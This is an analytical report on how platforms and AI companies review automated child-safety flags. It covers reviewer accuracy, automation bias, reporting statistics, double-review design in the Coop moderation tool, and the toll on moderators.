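Reading more messages may help a reviewer, but it also intrudes on people who may have done nothing wrong, including the child and anyone else in the chat. Kaushik and Hasan recommend judging conversations as a whole but reserving continuous monitoring for users the filter has repeatedly flagged. This would be cheaper and more private than monitoring everyone closely, but it would miss adults who had never triggered the filter.

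A reviewer can start a case with a small part of the conversation and open more only when there is a reason to. For example, the first view could contain the flagged messages, ten messages on either side, both users' stated ages and the date they first made contact. If that isn't enough, the reviewer could record what is still unclear and open the previous week's messages. Reading the full history should require a supervisor's approval, unless a child may be in immediate danger.

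Suppose 100 flagged chats have 2,000 messages each. If reviewers can settle 60 chats after reading 20 messages in each and 30 chats after reading 200 in each, and have to read the other 10 in full, they read 27,200 messages instead of 200,000.

Summaries can reduce the intrusion further. A reviewer can check whether an adult is approaching many children without reading all the adult's chats. It may be enough to see that the adult contacted 45 teenagers in a month and that six of them blocked the account. A high number can justify opening more of the flagged chat, but it doesn't prove grooming, since a youth football coach might also message 45 teenagers.

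### AI services

On an AI service, the flagged item may be a file the user uploaded, a prompt the user typed or an output the model produced. An uploaded image raises the same questions as one on any other platform. A prompt may be an attempt to create abuse material, or it may come from a survivor, a novelist or a moderator asking about policy. If an output is worse than anything the user asked for, the model may be at fault, so the reviewer needs to see the prompt and output together.

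OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025) explains that the company compares uploads with hashes of known CSAM and runs Thorn's classifier to find new material. OpenAI also checks prompts and monitors for sexual roleplay or stories involving children. Its trained experts review content only after a classifier has flagged it. The company reports all the CSAM it finds, including requests to create it, and bans the accounts involved. For fictional roleplay, it bans the user but reports the account to NCMEC only when apparent CSAM is involved.

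OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to NCMEC in the first half of 2026, covering 126,226 pieces of content. A year earlier the figure was 75,027, and in the first half of 2024 it was 947, according to TechStory. The totals don't separate uploads from prompts. They also include follow-up reports and repeated reports about the same user, as OpenAI notes, so they are not a count of offenders.

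Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, bans content that sexualises minors even in fiction or roleplay, according to Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers*. Claude does not produce photorealistic images or video, so flagged images there are mostly ones that users have uploaded. Anthropic (2026) lists 15,079 reports to NCMEC for the first half of 2026:

- 12,614 came from hash matches.
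- 2,018 came from a classifier for new CSAM.
- 193 concerned grooming, trafficking, imminent risk to a child or similar exploitation.

These add up to 14,825, and Anthropic does not explain the other 254. It reported 613 pieces of content in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second. It used only hash matching in the first half and had added classifiers by the second, so some of the growth probably reflects better detection.

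Anthropic's *CSAM Detection and Reporting* (2026) describes an automatic process for hash matches. Software compares each uploaded image with NCMEC's list. Anthropic reports any match and notifies the user, who can email the company about a mistake. The page mentions no human check before the report. Because Anthropic uses near matching, whether reporting without a human check would be justified depends on how close a match has to be.

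Human review matters more for the 2,018 classifier reports, but Anthropic does not say whether anyone confirmed them before they were sent. If nobody did, and 13% were wrong, as at Yubo, Anthropic would have wrongly reported someone about 260 times.

Many people use these models through another company's app, so each company may have only part of the evidence. The AI company has the prompt and the output, while the app's developer may know the user's age and history. OpenAI notifies developers when their users try to create or upload abuse material, and gives them a chance to ban the user. In *Build with child safety in mind*, OpenAI asks developers to attach a stable, anonymised identifier to each user so that both companies can trace a flag to the same person. It also recommends that higher-risk products have people review signals with high confidence or high severity, which would cover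 even a doubtful sign that a child is in danger.

### An ambiguous case from flag to decision

Suppose a messaging service's classifier gives a photo a score of 0.97, and the service has found by sampling that about 55% of flags in that range are correct. The photo is not on any hash list. A user who claims to be 17 sent it to one who claims to be 19. The service hides it from both users but leaves their accounts open until someone has reviewed the photo.

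The reviewer decides that the picture is CSAM if the person in it is under 18, but can't tell by looking whether the person is 17 or 19. The reviewer records these two findings separately, and a second reviewer agrees with both.

The first reviewer then reads the ten messages before the picture and the ten after it. The sender mentions a school exam, which makes an age of 17 more plausible. The recipient had asked for the picture three times, and the sender had refused twice. That is a good reason to read the previous week's messages, where the recipient asks the sender to keep their friendship secret. A summary of the recipient's account shows that he contacted 45 teenagers that month and six of them blocked him.

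The service removes the picture, suspends the recipient and passes the case to a senior investigator. It sends NCMEC a report with the picture and the relevant messages, and explains that the sender's age comes from the account and the remark about the exam, not from proof of identity. The sender keeps their account and receives information about getting help.

Different messages could have led to a different decision about the same picture. If both users had been 17, had known each other for a year and had exchanged pictures without pressure, the service would still have removed the picture and, if it was a US company, reported it. But it would have described the exchange as apparently consensual and had little reason to close either account. If the messages had shown convincingly that the sender was a 24-year-old who had entered the wrong birth year, the service would have restored the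 picture and recorded the flag as a false positive.

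## How much accuracy human review adds

Suppose 90% of a platform's flags are right, and a reviewer confirms 95% of the right flags and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 flags, the reviewer confirms 855 of the 900 right ones and 10 of the 100 wrong ones. Precision rises from 90% to about 98.8%, since 855 of the 865 confirmed flags are right. The reviewer also rejects 45 real cases, or 5% of those the software found.

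Now suppose the reviewer accepts half of the wrong flags, because the features that misled the software also mislead people. The reviewer then confirms 855 correct flags and 50 wrong ones, so precision is only about 94.5%, and the platform still loses 45 real cases.

Odds give a simple formula for this. Let s be the share of right flags that the reviewer confirms, and a the share of wrong flags that the reviewer accepts. (In the earlier decision rule, s is 1 − m and a is 1 − r.) Then

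odds after review = odds before review × (s ÷ a)

Suppose the odds that a flag is correct start at 9 to 1. If reviewers confirm 95% of correct flags and 10% of wrong ones, a confirmation multiplies those odds by 9.5, to 85.5 to 1. If they confirm 50% of wrong flags, it multiplies the odds by only 1.9. A reviewer who confirms every flag leaves the odds unchanged.

The table applies the formula to software of different quality, with s at 95% throughout.

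| Precision before review | After review, a = 10% | After review, a = 50% | Real cases lost per 1,000 flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 7.9% | 1.7% | Fewer than 1 |
| 50% | 90.5% | 65.5% | 25 |
| 90% | 98.8% | 94.5% | 45 |
| 99.5% | 99.95% | 99.7% | About 50 |

The last row is close to the precision that Google reported for its hash matches in 2024. At that precision, a reviewer with an a of 10% would catch four or five wrong flags in every 1,000 flags but wrongly clear about 50 correct ones. In the first row, most confirmed flags would still be wrong. To reach 90% precision in that row, a reviewer would have to accept fewer than one in every 1,000 wrong flags. That is possible if nearly all the wrongly flagged content is obviously harmless, as it may have been when Amazon checked its million reports, but not if the content is hard to judge.

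Companies that publish data on human review usually report how many flags their reviewers reject, but not how often the reviewers are mistaken. The software's precision, meaning the share of its flags that are correct, is therefore uncertain too. Yubo's moderators confirmed 87% of flags in 2024. If they confirmed 95% of the correct flags and 10% of the wrong ones, about 91% of all flags were correct. If they instead confirmed 50% of the wrong ones, the figure would be about 82%.

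Bluesky's public records give outsiders a rare view of human review, though for general content rather than child-safety decisions. Singh and colleagues treated the delay before Bluesky labelled a post as a sign of whether a person was involved. The median delay was 7.1 seconds for pornography and 8.4 days for rudeness. But their precision figure covers all the labels together, so it doesn't show how much accuracy human review added. Even separate figures would be hard to compare, because rudeness is harder to judge than pornography.

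### When the same picture fools everyone

A reviewer who rarely makes mistakes with ordinary pictures may make many with wrongly flagged ones, because the software has picked out the harmless pictures that look most like abuse. To measure how often reviewers make these mistakes, a platform has to test them on harmless pictures that its software actually flagged. A test on random holiday photographs would make them look much more accurate than they are.

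Shared mistakes also reduce the value of a second reviewer. Suppose that 80 of the 100 wrong flags are easy to recognise as harmless, and the other 20 are sexual pictures of young-looking adults. The first reviewer accepts 5% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones, which makes 4 + 14 = 18 wrong flags. If the platform requires a second reviewer to confirm each flag, and that reviewer accepts easy and hard ones at the same rates, about 10 wrong flags remain, nearly all of them hard ones. A platform that assumed the second reviewer would accept 18% of the remaining flags, as the first did of the original 100, would expect only about 3.

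However, 14 of the 18 are hard pictures, which the second reviewer would also find hard. A second reviewer with the same error rates would accept about 10 of the 18, three times as many as expected. Requiring both reviewers to confirm would also increase the number of real cases lost, from 45 to about 88 if their mistakes on correct flags were independent.

For the hard pictures, evidence such as the publisher's age records can therefore help more than another opinion.

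### How often people agree about abuse images

Researchers can seldom test whether reviewers classify abuse images correctly, because often nobody knows the child's age or how the picture was made. Instead, they usually measure how much reviewers agree with each other.

In *The Challenges of Identifying and Classifying Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2017), Kloess, Woodhams and colleagues had five people sort images from a closed UK police case into illegal images of children and everything else. One was a researcher who had spent more than eight years in a national police unit dealing with child sexual abuse. The other four were police employees whose current jobs did not involve classifying such images. Each pair sorted between 1,212 and 2,233 of the same images.

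The pairs agreed on 87% to 95% of the images, but most of that agreement was on images that neither coder considered illegal. Both coders considered an image illegal in only 30% to 60% of the cases where at least one did.

One pair's published percentages imply roughly the following split for every 1,000 images:

- Both coders considered 58 illegal.
- Only one coder considered another 80 illegal.
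- Neither considered the remaining 862 illegal.

This pair agreed 92% of the time, but they disagreed about more suspected abuse images than they agreed on. A platform's review queue has far fewer obviously harmless images than a suspect's hard drive, so the lower percentages probably better indicate how often its reviewers would disagree.

Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In this study it ranged from 0.39 to 0.73.

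The coders disagreed most about images of teenagers. The researchers later discussed some of the images with the coders. Of the 20 on which all five coders had agreed, 17 showed children who had not reached puberty, while only 9 of the 36 on which they had disagreed clearly did. One coder said she had marked borderline images as illegal in case they were, and thought she might have decided differently on another day.

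In a later study, *The challenges of identifying and classifying child sexual exploitation material*, Kloess, Woodhams and Hamilton-Giachritsis (2021) asked five UK police analysts who do this work every day to place each of 99 images in one of three legal categories of severity. The analysts agreed almost perfectly (kappa = 0.91). In one of the 495 decisions, an analyst put an image that clearly belonged in the most severe category into the least severe one, probably by accident.

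These results don't show that experience removes most of the disagreement. The images came from cases that had ended in convictions, and the head of the unit had chosen them to cover different ages and levels of severity. The analysts were mostly deciding how serious an illegal image was, whereas a platform's reviewer has to decide whether an image is illegal.

The Dutch police experiment described earlier is closer to that decision, because its reviewers could also choose "other". When they could not see each other's votes, they agreed on 89.4% of files. If each was right equally often, their mistakes were independent and there were effectively only two choices, their accuracy x would satisfy

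x² + (1 − x)² = 0.894

This gives about 94%, close to the 95% in the opening example. If they tended to make the same mistakes, they could have been less accurate and still agreed as often. They also found images harder than videos (kappa of 0.60 versus 0.81).

Rottier and colleagues suggest that a third reviewer is worthwhile where a false-positive rate of 8% would be unacceptable, because a third vote exposed disagreement in about 8% of files. But a disagreement is not necessarily a false positive, since the dissenting reviewer may be wrong, for example by rejecting a real abuse image.

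The Dutch reviewers said that when they were unsure, they tended not to classify an image as CSAM. One would not classify it as CSAM even when they suspected the person was under 18. One of the British analysts similarly considered whether a jury would be confident that an image showed a child. This caution makes sense for evidence in a criminal trial. On a platform, it would lower both a and s, so fewer innocent users would be reported but more real cases would be missed. A platform that hires former police analysts should therefore tell them what standard to apply.

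### Judging the age of teenagers

People tend to overestimate teenagers' ages. For *How old was she?* (2021), Norja, Karlsson and colleagues showed facial photographs of 240 people aged 12 to 18 to 869 volunteers, most of them living in Finland. Across nearly 32,000 estimates, the volunteers overestimated age by an average of 3.51 years. The overestimates were larger for younger girls than for younger boys, and larger when the person was smiling or a girl was wearing make-up. Male volunteers overestimated more than female volunteers.

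With an average error of that size, a girl of 15 would look 18 or 19. A reviewer who made the same mistake about a sexual image of her would dismiss a correct flag. A second reviewer might not help, because most people err in the same direction.

The volunteers were ordinary members of the public looking only at faces, so trained reviewers might do better, but training does not guarantee accuracy. The five British analysts also estimated ages, and their average estimates for the same set of images ranged from 4.1 to 7.7 years. For a typical image, the highest and lowest estimates were four to five years apart. This rarely affected whether they thought the image showed a child, because most of the children were very young. A four-year gap matters much more when one analyst thinks a person is 16 and another thinks 20.

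People can also mistake adults for minors. Kloess and colleagues describe a 2009 experiment in which doctors and laypeople judged whether women in legal pornography were adults. All of them were, but both groups performed poorly, and the doctors, who included paediatricians and gynaecologists, did no better than the laypeople. This is compatible with the Finnish result, because adult sites sometimes try to make performers look younger than they are, while the volunteers in Finland saw ordinary portraits of teenagers.

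Overestimating a teenager's age lowers s and misses a real case, while underestimating an adult's age raises a and may lead to a police report about a lawful picture. A test of reviewers' skill therefore needs images of both older teenagers and young adults, all with documented ages.

Reviewers may also be less reliable for some groups. All five British analysts found it harder to judge the ages of boys and of children who were not white. One suggested that this was because most of the images they saw showed white girls. The Dutch reviewers also had difficulty judging age across ethnic groups. A global platform's error rate for users in some countries could be much higher than its average.

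### The Allegheny County hotline

People can correct a machine when they have information that it lacks or has wrong. Some of the best evidence comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff decide which calls about possible abuse or neglect to investigate.

The staff know what the caller said and can consult county records with hundreds of details about the people involved. Nobody can use all of that systematically during a call, so the county introduced a tool that reduces the records to a single risk score. In its guidelines, the county strongly encourages staff to investigate the highest-scoring cases.

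For a time, the tool miscalculated some of its inputs and showed staff the wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues used this fault as a natural experiment in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). They compared the scores staff saw with the scores the tool should have shown, and examined what staff decided in each case.

Staff had changed their decisions after the tool was introduced, so they were taking it into account. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. A summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* links this to their access to the original records. Some of the wrong inputs concerned a family's earlier contact with child-welfare services, which staff could look up.

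The hotline finding applies best to flags about conversations and accounts. If software flags an adult for messaging a 13-year-old, and the reviewer can see that she is his daughter, the reviewer can correct the flag just as the hotline staff corrected a score. The finding applies poorly to a single cropped photograph, because the reviewer has only the same evidence as the software.

The study shows that staff relied less on wrong scores than on right ones, but it does not show how often their final decisions were correct. That is hard to estimate because when staff decide against an investigation, the county may never learn whether a child was in danger. Platforms, too, may never learn whether the flags their reviewers dismissed were correct.

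In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng and colleagues (2022) later studied four years of hotline decisions and interviewed staff. If decisions had been based on the scores alone, the investigation rate for Black children would have been 20 percentage points higher than for white children. With the staff's actual decisions, the gap was 9 points. Staff said they considered the whole situation and made allowances for what the tool could not take into account.

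The hotline study shows that people can change which groups bear the consequences of a system's mistakes. It doesn't show that the smaller gap made decisions more accurate, because it cannot establish what the right gap would have been. On a platform, human review could make disparities worse, for example if reviewers are less able to judge the ages of children from some ethnic groups. Platforms therefore have reason to measure disparities before and after review rather than assume that review will reduce them.

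### Trusting the software too much

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. It can lead a person to follow a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it (an error of commission) or to overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it (an error of omission). People can also make the opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, which is ignoring a useful system because they have seen it fail.

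Wrong suggestions from an automated system can make human reviewers much less accurate. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category for about 80% of mammograms when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

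If child-safety reviewers accepted wrong flags as often as the most experienced radiologists went wrong after a bad suggestion, a would be about 54%, and precision after review in the opening example would be 94.0% instead of 98.8%. The comparison is rough because the radiologists had several categories to choose from and could choose a wrong one that didn't match the suggestion. But the experiment suggests that experienced people are also at risk when they see the machine's answer before forming their own.

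Some direct evidence suggests that earlier answers influence people who classify abuse images, although those answers came from colleagues rather than software. When the Dutch reviewers could see previous votes, one of them agreed with the others in 96.2% of cases when voting second and 98.0% when voting third. The difference is small but consistent with the reviewer being influenced more by two visible votes than by one.

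The reviewers gave mixed accounts. One had looked at colleagues' answers in doubtful cases, but said that a classification also had to be defensible in court. They were more inclined to follow a colleague they knew and trusted. Reviewers could come to trust software that is usually right in the same way, and would then be least critical of the software that makes the fewest mistakes.

People are also more likely to miss things that seldom appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools among other objects on a cluttered screen. They missed 7% of the tools when half the screens contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

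The precision of a platform's flags determines which mistake this encourages. When 99% of flags are right, wrong flags are rare, so a reviewer may get used to confirming and stop looking for reasons not to. If only 1% are right, the reviewer may instead get used to dismissing flags and clear real cases of abuse. Speed could make both problems worse. One of the Dutch reviewers reported going through 120,000 images in a day, more than four a second over eight hours, and had probably missed something.

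The effect may not be the same size when people review abuse images. In most of these images the abuse fills the frame, so it is easier to find than a tool among clutter. The experiment more closely resembles the review of long chats, where a reviewer may have to notice two worrying messages among hundreds.

### Whether people and software do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone. The losses were mainly in tasks that involved making a decision. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but involving people tended to make the results worse when the AI was better.

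This supports automating exact matches to well-checked lists, where software is better, and having people review conversations, where they do better because they can see the history.

The experiments did not involve abuse material, and many were structured differently from platform review. Typically, a person saw the AI's advice and then decided every case, whereas a platform's reviewer normally sees only what the software has flagged. Reviewing flags cannot find abuse that the software missed, however skilled the reviewer is, so it can only lower recall or leave it unchanged.

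The comparison with the better of the two is also stricter than a platform may need. "People alone" isn't a realistic option, because no platform could have people look at billions of uploads without software. The platform needs to know whether reviewed flags lead to better decisions than unreviewed ones.

### Ben Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies. According to Green, the evidence suggests that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask of them, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong. Laws that require human review usually assume that it works, and Green argues that this assumption is mistaken.

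Green's second argument is that the rules can do harm by making a flawed system seem acceptable. An agency can adopt an unreliable tool and answer criticism by pointing to the person who has the final say. If something goes wrong, the agency or the tool's supplier can blame that person. He proposes that agencies should first have to justify using the tool at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public should then be able to review and approve the decision before the agency adopts the tool.

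Green's argument about governments also applies to some rules for platforms. The EU's temporary rules require a person to confirm new material before a company reports it, but they set no standard for how accurate that person must be. Suppose half the flags from a company's classifier are wrong, and its reviewers accept half of those. The company would meet the requirement, yet about a third of its reports would be wrong. If it described them as "confirmed by trained staff", the police might also trust them more than they should.

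One reply is that oversight works under some conditions and fails under others. The Allegheny study supports this, because the staff had their own information and could override the score. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person can oversee a system effectively if they have the power to change the outcome, a good enough understanding of the situation, control over their own actions and the right intentions. A reviewer who has four seconds per file and cannot see the surrounding messages does not understand the situation well enough.

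Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, point out that besides correcting errors, a person may be there to explain a decision, take responsibility for it or treat the user with respect. They argue that lawmakers should say which role they intend and design the rest of the system to support it. A user who has lost an account may reasonably want to talk to a person even if that person is no more accurate than the software. That reason is weaker for reviewing flags before a police report, because the user doesn't know about the review and its main purpose is to prevent mistakes.

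Green's argument is a convincing criticism of rules that count any human involvement as a safeguard, but it does not show that platforms should stop reviewing flags. Even the weaker reviewer in the opening example cuts wrong flags from 100 to 50. A platform should have to show its reviewers' s and a before it relies on them to justify using a weak classifier. If it cannot, the number of people who approved a report is little evidence that the report is right.

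### Language models as second readers

A language model could recheck every flag without getting tired or exposing another person to the material. But it won't improve precision much if it makes the same mistakes as the first classifier.

*Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on four collections of text. The models had to apply one criterion at a time, such as whether the wording was offensive or whether the author intended harm. They often flagged mild, joking or quoted language and missed hostile intentions that the author had not stated openly.

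On one collection of online comments, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged intention correctly 92% of the time but found only 25% of the comments with harmful intentions. GPT-5.2 found 33%. On another collection, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 80% and GPT-5.2 found 90%.

Similar mistakes in child-safety review would be serious. If the first classifier also relies too much on wording, the reviewing model would confirm the classifier's mistaken flag on a survivor's account of abuse. The model might also clear a correct flag on a groomer whose messages look friendly.

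The study did not compare the models with working moderators, and its criteria were not specific to child exploitation. Most of its reference labels came from another language model, GPT-4.1, whose scores the researchers converted into labels using fixed rules. For intention, these labels matched human labels from an existing collection 75% of the time. Some of the models' apparent mistakes may therefore be errors in the labels, and newer models may do better.

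Levi and colleagues (2025), in *AI vs. Human Moderators*, compared models directly with human reviewers on videos that advertisers might want to avoid. The human reviewers scored 0.98 on the F1 measure and the best model scored 0.91, but the human reviewers cost far more. The task did not include child sexual abuse, so the result is weak evidence of whether a model could judge a teenager's age or recognise grooming.

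Kaushik and Hasan's study of Roblox tested child-safety content, but its human labels came from the researchers, not professional moderators. Their model found 71.4% of the unsafe blocks of chat. If a platform used a model with that recall to decide which flags to keep, it would lose about 29% of the correct ones, compared with 5% for the reviewer in the opening example.

None of these studies tested abuse images. Possessing such images is a crime, so only a few authorised organisations could carry out a proper comparison. Of the 14 experts Rottier and colleagues interviewed, five thought AI could support the first or second review, while six would use it only to decide which cases people should see first.

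On the present evidence, a platform shouldn't let a language model clear a flag or confirm a police report on its own. It could use one to look for real cases that a reviewer has cleared by mistake. In the opening example, the reviewer clears 135 flags, of which 45 are real cases. A model that detected 71% of those would send back about 32. If it also sent back half of the 90 wrong flags, a second person would have 77 flags to check instead of 135. The benefit would be smaller if the model tended to miss the same cases as the reviewer. The platform could test for this by having people recheck a random sample of the flags that both had cleared.

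## Setting up the review and protecting the reviewers

Most flags need only one reviewer. A doubtful or serious case may also need a second reviewer, a specialist, and someone with authority to make the final decision, such as the company's head of child safety. Coop, ROOST's free moderation tool, provides part of this process, and a company has to build the rest. According to ROOST's *Coop 1.0*, any organisation can run the tool on its own servers, and it covers review, enforcement and reporting to NCMEC.

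### How a case moves through Coop

Coop has seven user roles, and only administrators, moderation managers and child safety moderators can open child-safety cases. Ordinary moderators can work on other queues but can't see these cases or earlier decisions about them, according to ROOST's *Coop User Guide*.

Possessing CSAM is a federal crime in the United States. Companies have legal protection when they handle it to meet their reporting duties, but they must give as few employees as possible access to it. A company should therefore take legal advice before it uses real abuse images to train or test staff, or sends them to a contractor.

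When a flag arrives, Coop gathers every image and video associated with the flagged user into one case, according to ROOST's *Child Safety (NCMEC)*. Later flags about the same user join the open case. NCMEC then gets one full report instead of several partial ones, and the reviewer can see whether a doubtful picture belongs to a series. But if the software wrongly flags one photograph in a family's collection of 3,000, the reviewer gets all 3,000. Opening the collection in stages, as with long chats, would be less intrusive.

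Coop gives reviewers the oldest case in a queue first. That is fair to users who are waiting for a decision, but a chat in which an adult is arranging to meet a child could sit behind hundreds of older pictures. Sorting by the software's score isn't much better, because the score measures how likely the flag is to be right, not how much danger a child is in. A better order starts with the cases that have the highest value of

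(chance that the flag is right × harm per hour of delay) ÷ minutes needed to review it

Suppose a flagged chat has a 30% chance of being grooming, each hour of delay does 100 units of harm if it is, and a review takes 15 minutes. A new image has an 80% chance of being abusive, each hour of delay does 1 unit of harm if it is, and a review takes 1 minute. Multiplying the probability by the hourly harm and dividing by the review time in minutes gives 2 for the chat and 0.8 for the image, so the chat comes first even though its flag is less likely to be correct.

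A company can approximate this order in Coop by sending urgent types of case to a separate queue that staff empty first. The labels Thorn added to its classifier in 2026 can help sort images by severity, but a severe image that has circulated for ten years may be less urgent than a milder new one. Every queue also needs a maximum wait, or the least urgent cases may never reach a reviewer.

The reviewer should first see the flagged item and a little context, but not the software's score. In Coop, the reviewer then chooses a type of incident, such as online enticement, and classifies each file by whether the child has reached puberty and how explicit the content is. The reviewer can also add labels, for instance to mark a file as probably AI-generated or possibly made by the child. If there is nothing to report, the reviewer can close the case without action.

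ROOST's *Architecture* doesn't list "unsure" among Coop's possible decisions, so a reviewer who can't tell whether someone is 17 or 20 would have to guess, skip the case or pass it on. A company can fix this by creating a queue for specialists and telling reviewers to move doubtful cases there. It should also track how often each reviewer uses the queue. Someone who is never unsure about teenagers' ages is probably guessing, while someone who passes on 40% of cases may need more training.

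Coop can require a written reason for every decision, but most such settings are off by default, according to ROOST's *Organization Settings*. A company should turn this one on for new images and chats. A second reviewer can check a reason such as "sender mentions a school exam" but has little to check in "looks underage". If each reason takes 20 seconds to write, 3,000 decisions a day add about 17 hours of work. That time would be largely wasted on exact copies of known images.

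If the first reviewer recommends a serious step, such as reporting a user to the police over a new image, a second reviewer should judge the case independently. If they disagree or either is unsure, the case goes to a specialist, such as someone trained to recognise grooming or who knows the slang used in the chat. The final decision-maker needs to see only the cases that the specialist can't settle or whose consequences are unusually serious. That person should read the written reasons and be free to reject the recommendation. An urgent case should skip any part of this process that would delay protecting a child.

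### Hiding the machine's score

Hiding the score until the reviewer has recorded a first judgement should reduce automation bias, though the evidence is indirect. Wrong suggestions misled even experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment, but the researchers did not test whether hiding the suggestions at first would have helped.

Hiding the automated score temporarily deprives reviewers of useful information, since a well-calibrated score can be more accurate than a person's guess. The company can show the score after the reviewer's first judgement, let the reviewer change the answer, and record both answers. It can then use cases with known answers to check whether seeing the score helps. If reviewers changed 30 answers after seeing the score and 20 of those changes were mistakes, the company should keep it hidden.

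Hiding the automated system's confidence score isn't enough if the reviewer can guess it from the name of the queue. A queue called "high-confidence CSAM" reveals the system's conclusion before the reviewer has opened anything.

### Independent double review

Requiring two people to confirm each flag reduces false accusations but misses more real cases. Adding a third reviewer can prevent most of those misses. The table uses the earlier example of 1,000 flags, 900 of them correct, where each reviewer confirms 95% of correct flags and 10% of wrong ones.

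| Method | Real cases confirmed | Wrong flags confirmed | Total reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 855 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Second reviewer must agree with each confirmation | 812 | 1 | 1,865 |
| Two reviewers for every flag, and a third if they disagree | 893 | 3 | About 2,100 |

These figures assume that reviewers make mistakes independently, so the real benefit will be smaller. For pictures that everyone finds hard, the third reviewer should be a specialist who can see more evidence.

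Double review also roughly doubles the staff time and the amount of abuse material people see. That is hard to justify for hiding a post, but much easier for a police report based on a new image. A company that double-reviews only confirmed flags should also recheck a random sample of cleared ones. Otherwise, it will catch false accusations but not real cases the first reviewer dismissed.

Coop does not yet support independent double review. It locks each case to one reviewer to avoid duplicate work. A second person examines a case if the user appeals, but ROOST's *Appeals* explains that this reviewer sees the original decision. ROOST's plans for the second half of 2026 list second reviews as a later step, along with routine sampling of decisions and "golden sets" (collections of cases with known answers).

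### Seeding the queue with known cases

A company can mix cases with known answers into the queue without telling reviewers which ones they are. This is the most direct way to measure how often reviewers accept wrong flags. These cases should be harmless pictures that the software actually flagged.

If a team reviews 100 such pictures and wrongly confirms 10, its true error rate is probably between 5% and 18%. At two minutes per picture, the test takes a little over three hours of staff time. But 100 pictures split among five reviewers are too few to rank them fairly, because each reviewer sees only 20. A reviewer who wrongly confirms 2 out of 20 could have a true error rate anywhere from 1% to 32%, so a company needs months of results before it judges individuals.

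Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026) used a similar check in an experiment on protecting moderators, reported in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*. They asked 369 volunteers to judge 32 images, of which 8 were harmless and 14 clearly broke the rules. Forty volunteers wrongly judged at least one harmless image, and another 15 made more than three mistakes on the clear violations. So 22 images with known answers were enough to identify 55 people whose judgements the researchers did not trust. Some may have been careful people who misread an ambiguous picture, so a specialist should check the seeded cases before a company uses them to assess staff.

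Testing whether reviewers miss real abuse is harder. Seeding the queue with known abuse images would expose staff to more of them, and US law restricts who may have access to the images. Rechecking a sample of cleared flags gives similar information without adding abuse images to the queue. Rare targets are easier to miss, so seeding harmless cases may also keep reviewers alert when nearly all flags are right. If 1 flag in 100 is wrong, adding 5 harmless cases to every 100 flags makes about 1 case in 18 harmless. Nobody appears to have tested this in child-safety review.

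### When review becomes a formality

A review can become a formality without anyone intending it when managers set a target for decisions per hour, the software is usually right, and approving a flag is quicker than explaining why it is wrong. The company still records that a person approved every report.

Coop's main dashboard shows decisions per moderator, which is useful for planning shifts but would encourage moderators to rush if managers used it to rank them. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, note that moderators often have about 10 to 30 seconds per decision and may make thousands in a shift. That may be enough time to judge spam, but 20 chat messages of ten words each take about 50 seconds to read at a normal speed. A reviewer who decides in 10 seconds can't have read them all.

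Agreement with the software is harder to interpret. If 90% of flags are right, the reviewers in the double-review example would confirm 86.5% of all flags, so someone who confirmed every flag would soon stand out. With hash matches that are right 99.5% of the time, a perfect reviewer would confirm 199 of every 200, and someone who never looked would confirm all 200. The company couldn't distinguish these two reviewers using one week's agreement figures, but seeded cases would quickly expose the one who never looked.

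| Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement near 100% | The software really is that accurate | Seed harmless flagged cases |
| A few seconds per decision | The cases are exact copies of known images | Compare the time with the length of each case |
| Missed seeded errors | The seeded cases are unusually hard | Have a specialist judge them |
| Second reviewers never disagree | The cases are easy | Make sure they can't see the first answer |
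| The same written reason every time | The cases really are alike | Read a sample of reasons beside the cases |

If the cause is a target, retraining the reviewer won't help much. The company has to allow more time or send fewer flags to each reviewer.

Coop lets a company hide the skip button from everyone except administrators, which stops reviewers from leaving hard cases to their colleagues. But a reviewer who is too distressed or unsure to judge a case may then click any answer to get past it. It seems better to keep the button and ask reviewers who use it often whether they need help.

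### Harm to reviewers

Spence and DeMarco surveyed 160 moderators at an international company, about 80% of its moderation staff. About a third saw CSAM at work.

- 24% had moderate to severe psychological distress.
- 34% had scores associated with clinical depression.
- 29% had low wellbeing.

An earlier online survey found higher rates of moderate to severe distress (35%) and of scores associated with depression (48%). Anyone could respond, so people harmed by the job may have been more likely to take part. The company survey may understate distress, because moderators who had already left in distress could not answer it. Neither survey shows how many of these people would have been distressed in another job.

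Moderators who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher on a 40-point distress scale than those who saw it weekly or monthly. They also reported more secondary trauma, or symptoms from exposure to other people's suffering. "Distressing content" included hate speech and other material, so the survey doesn't isolate the effect of CSAM.

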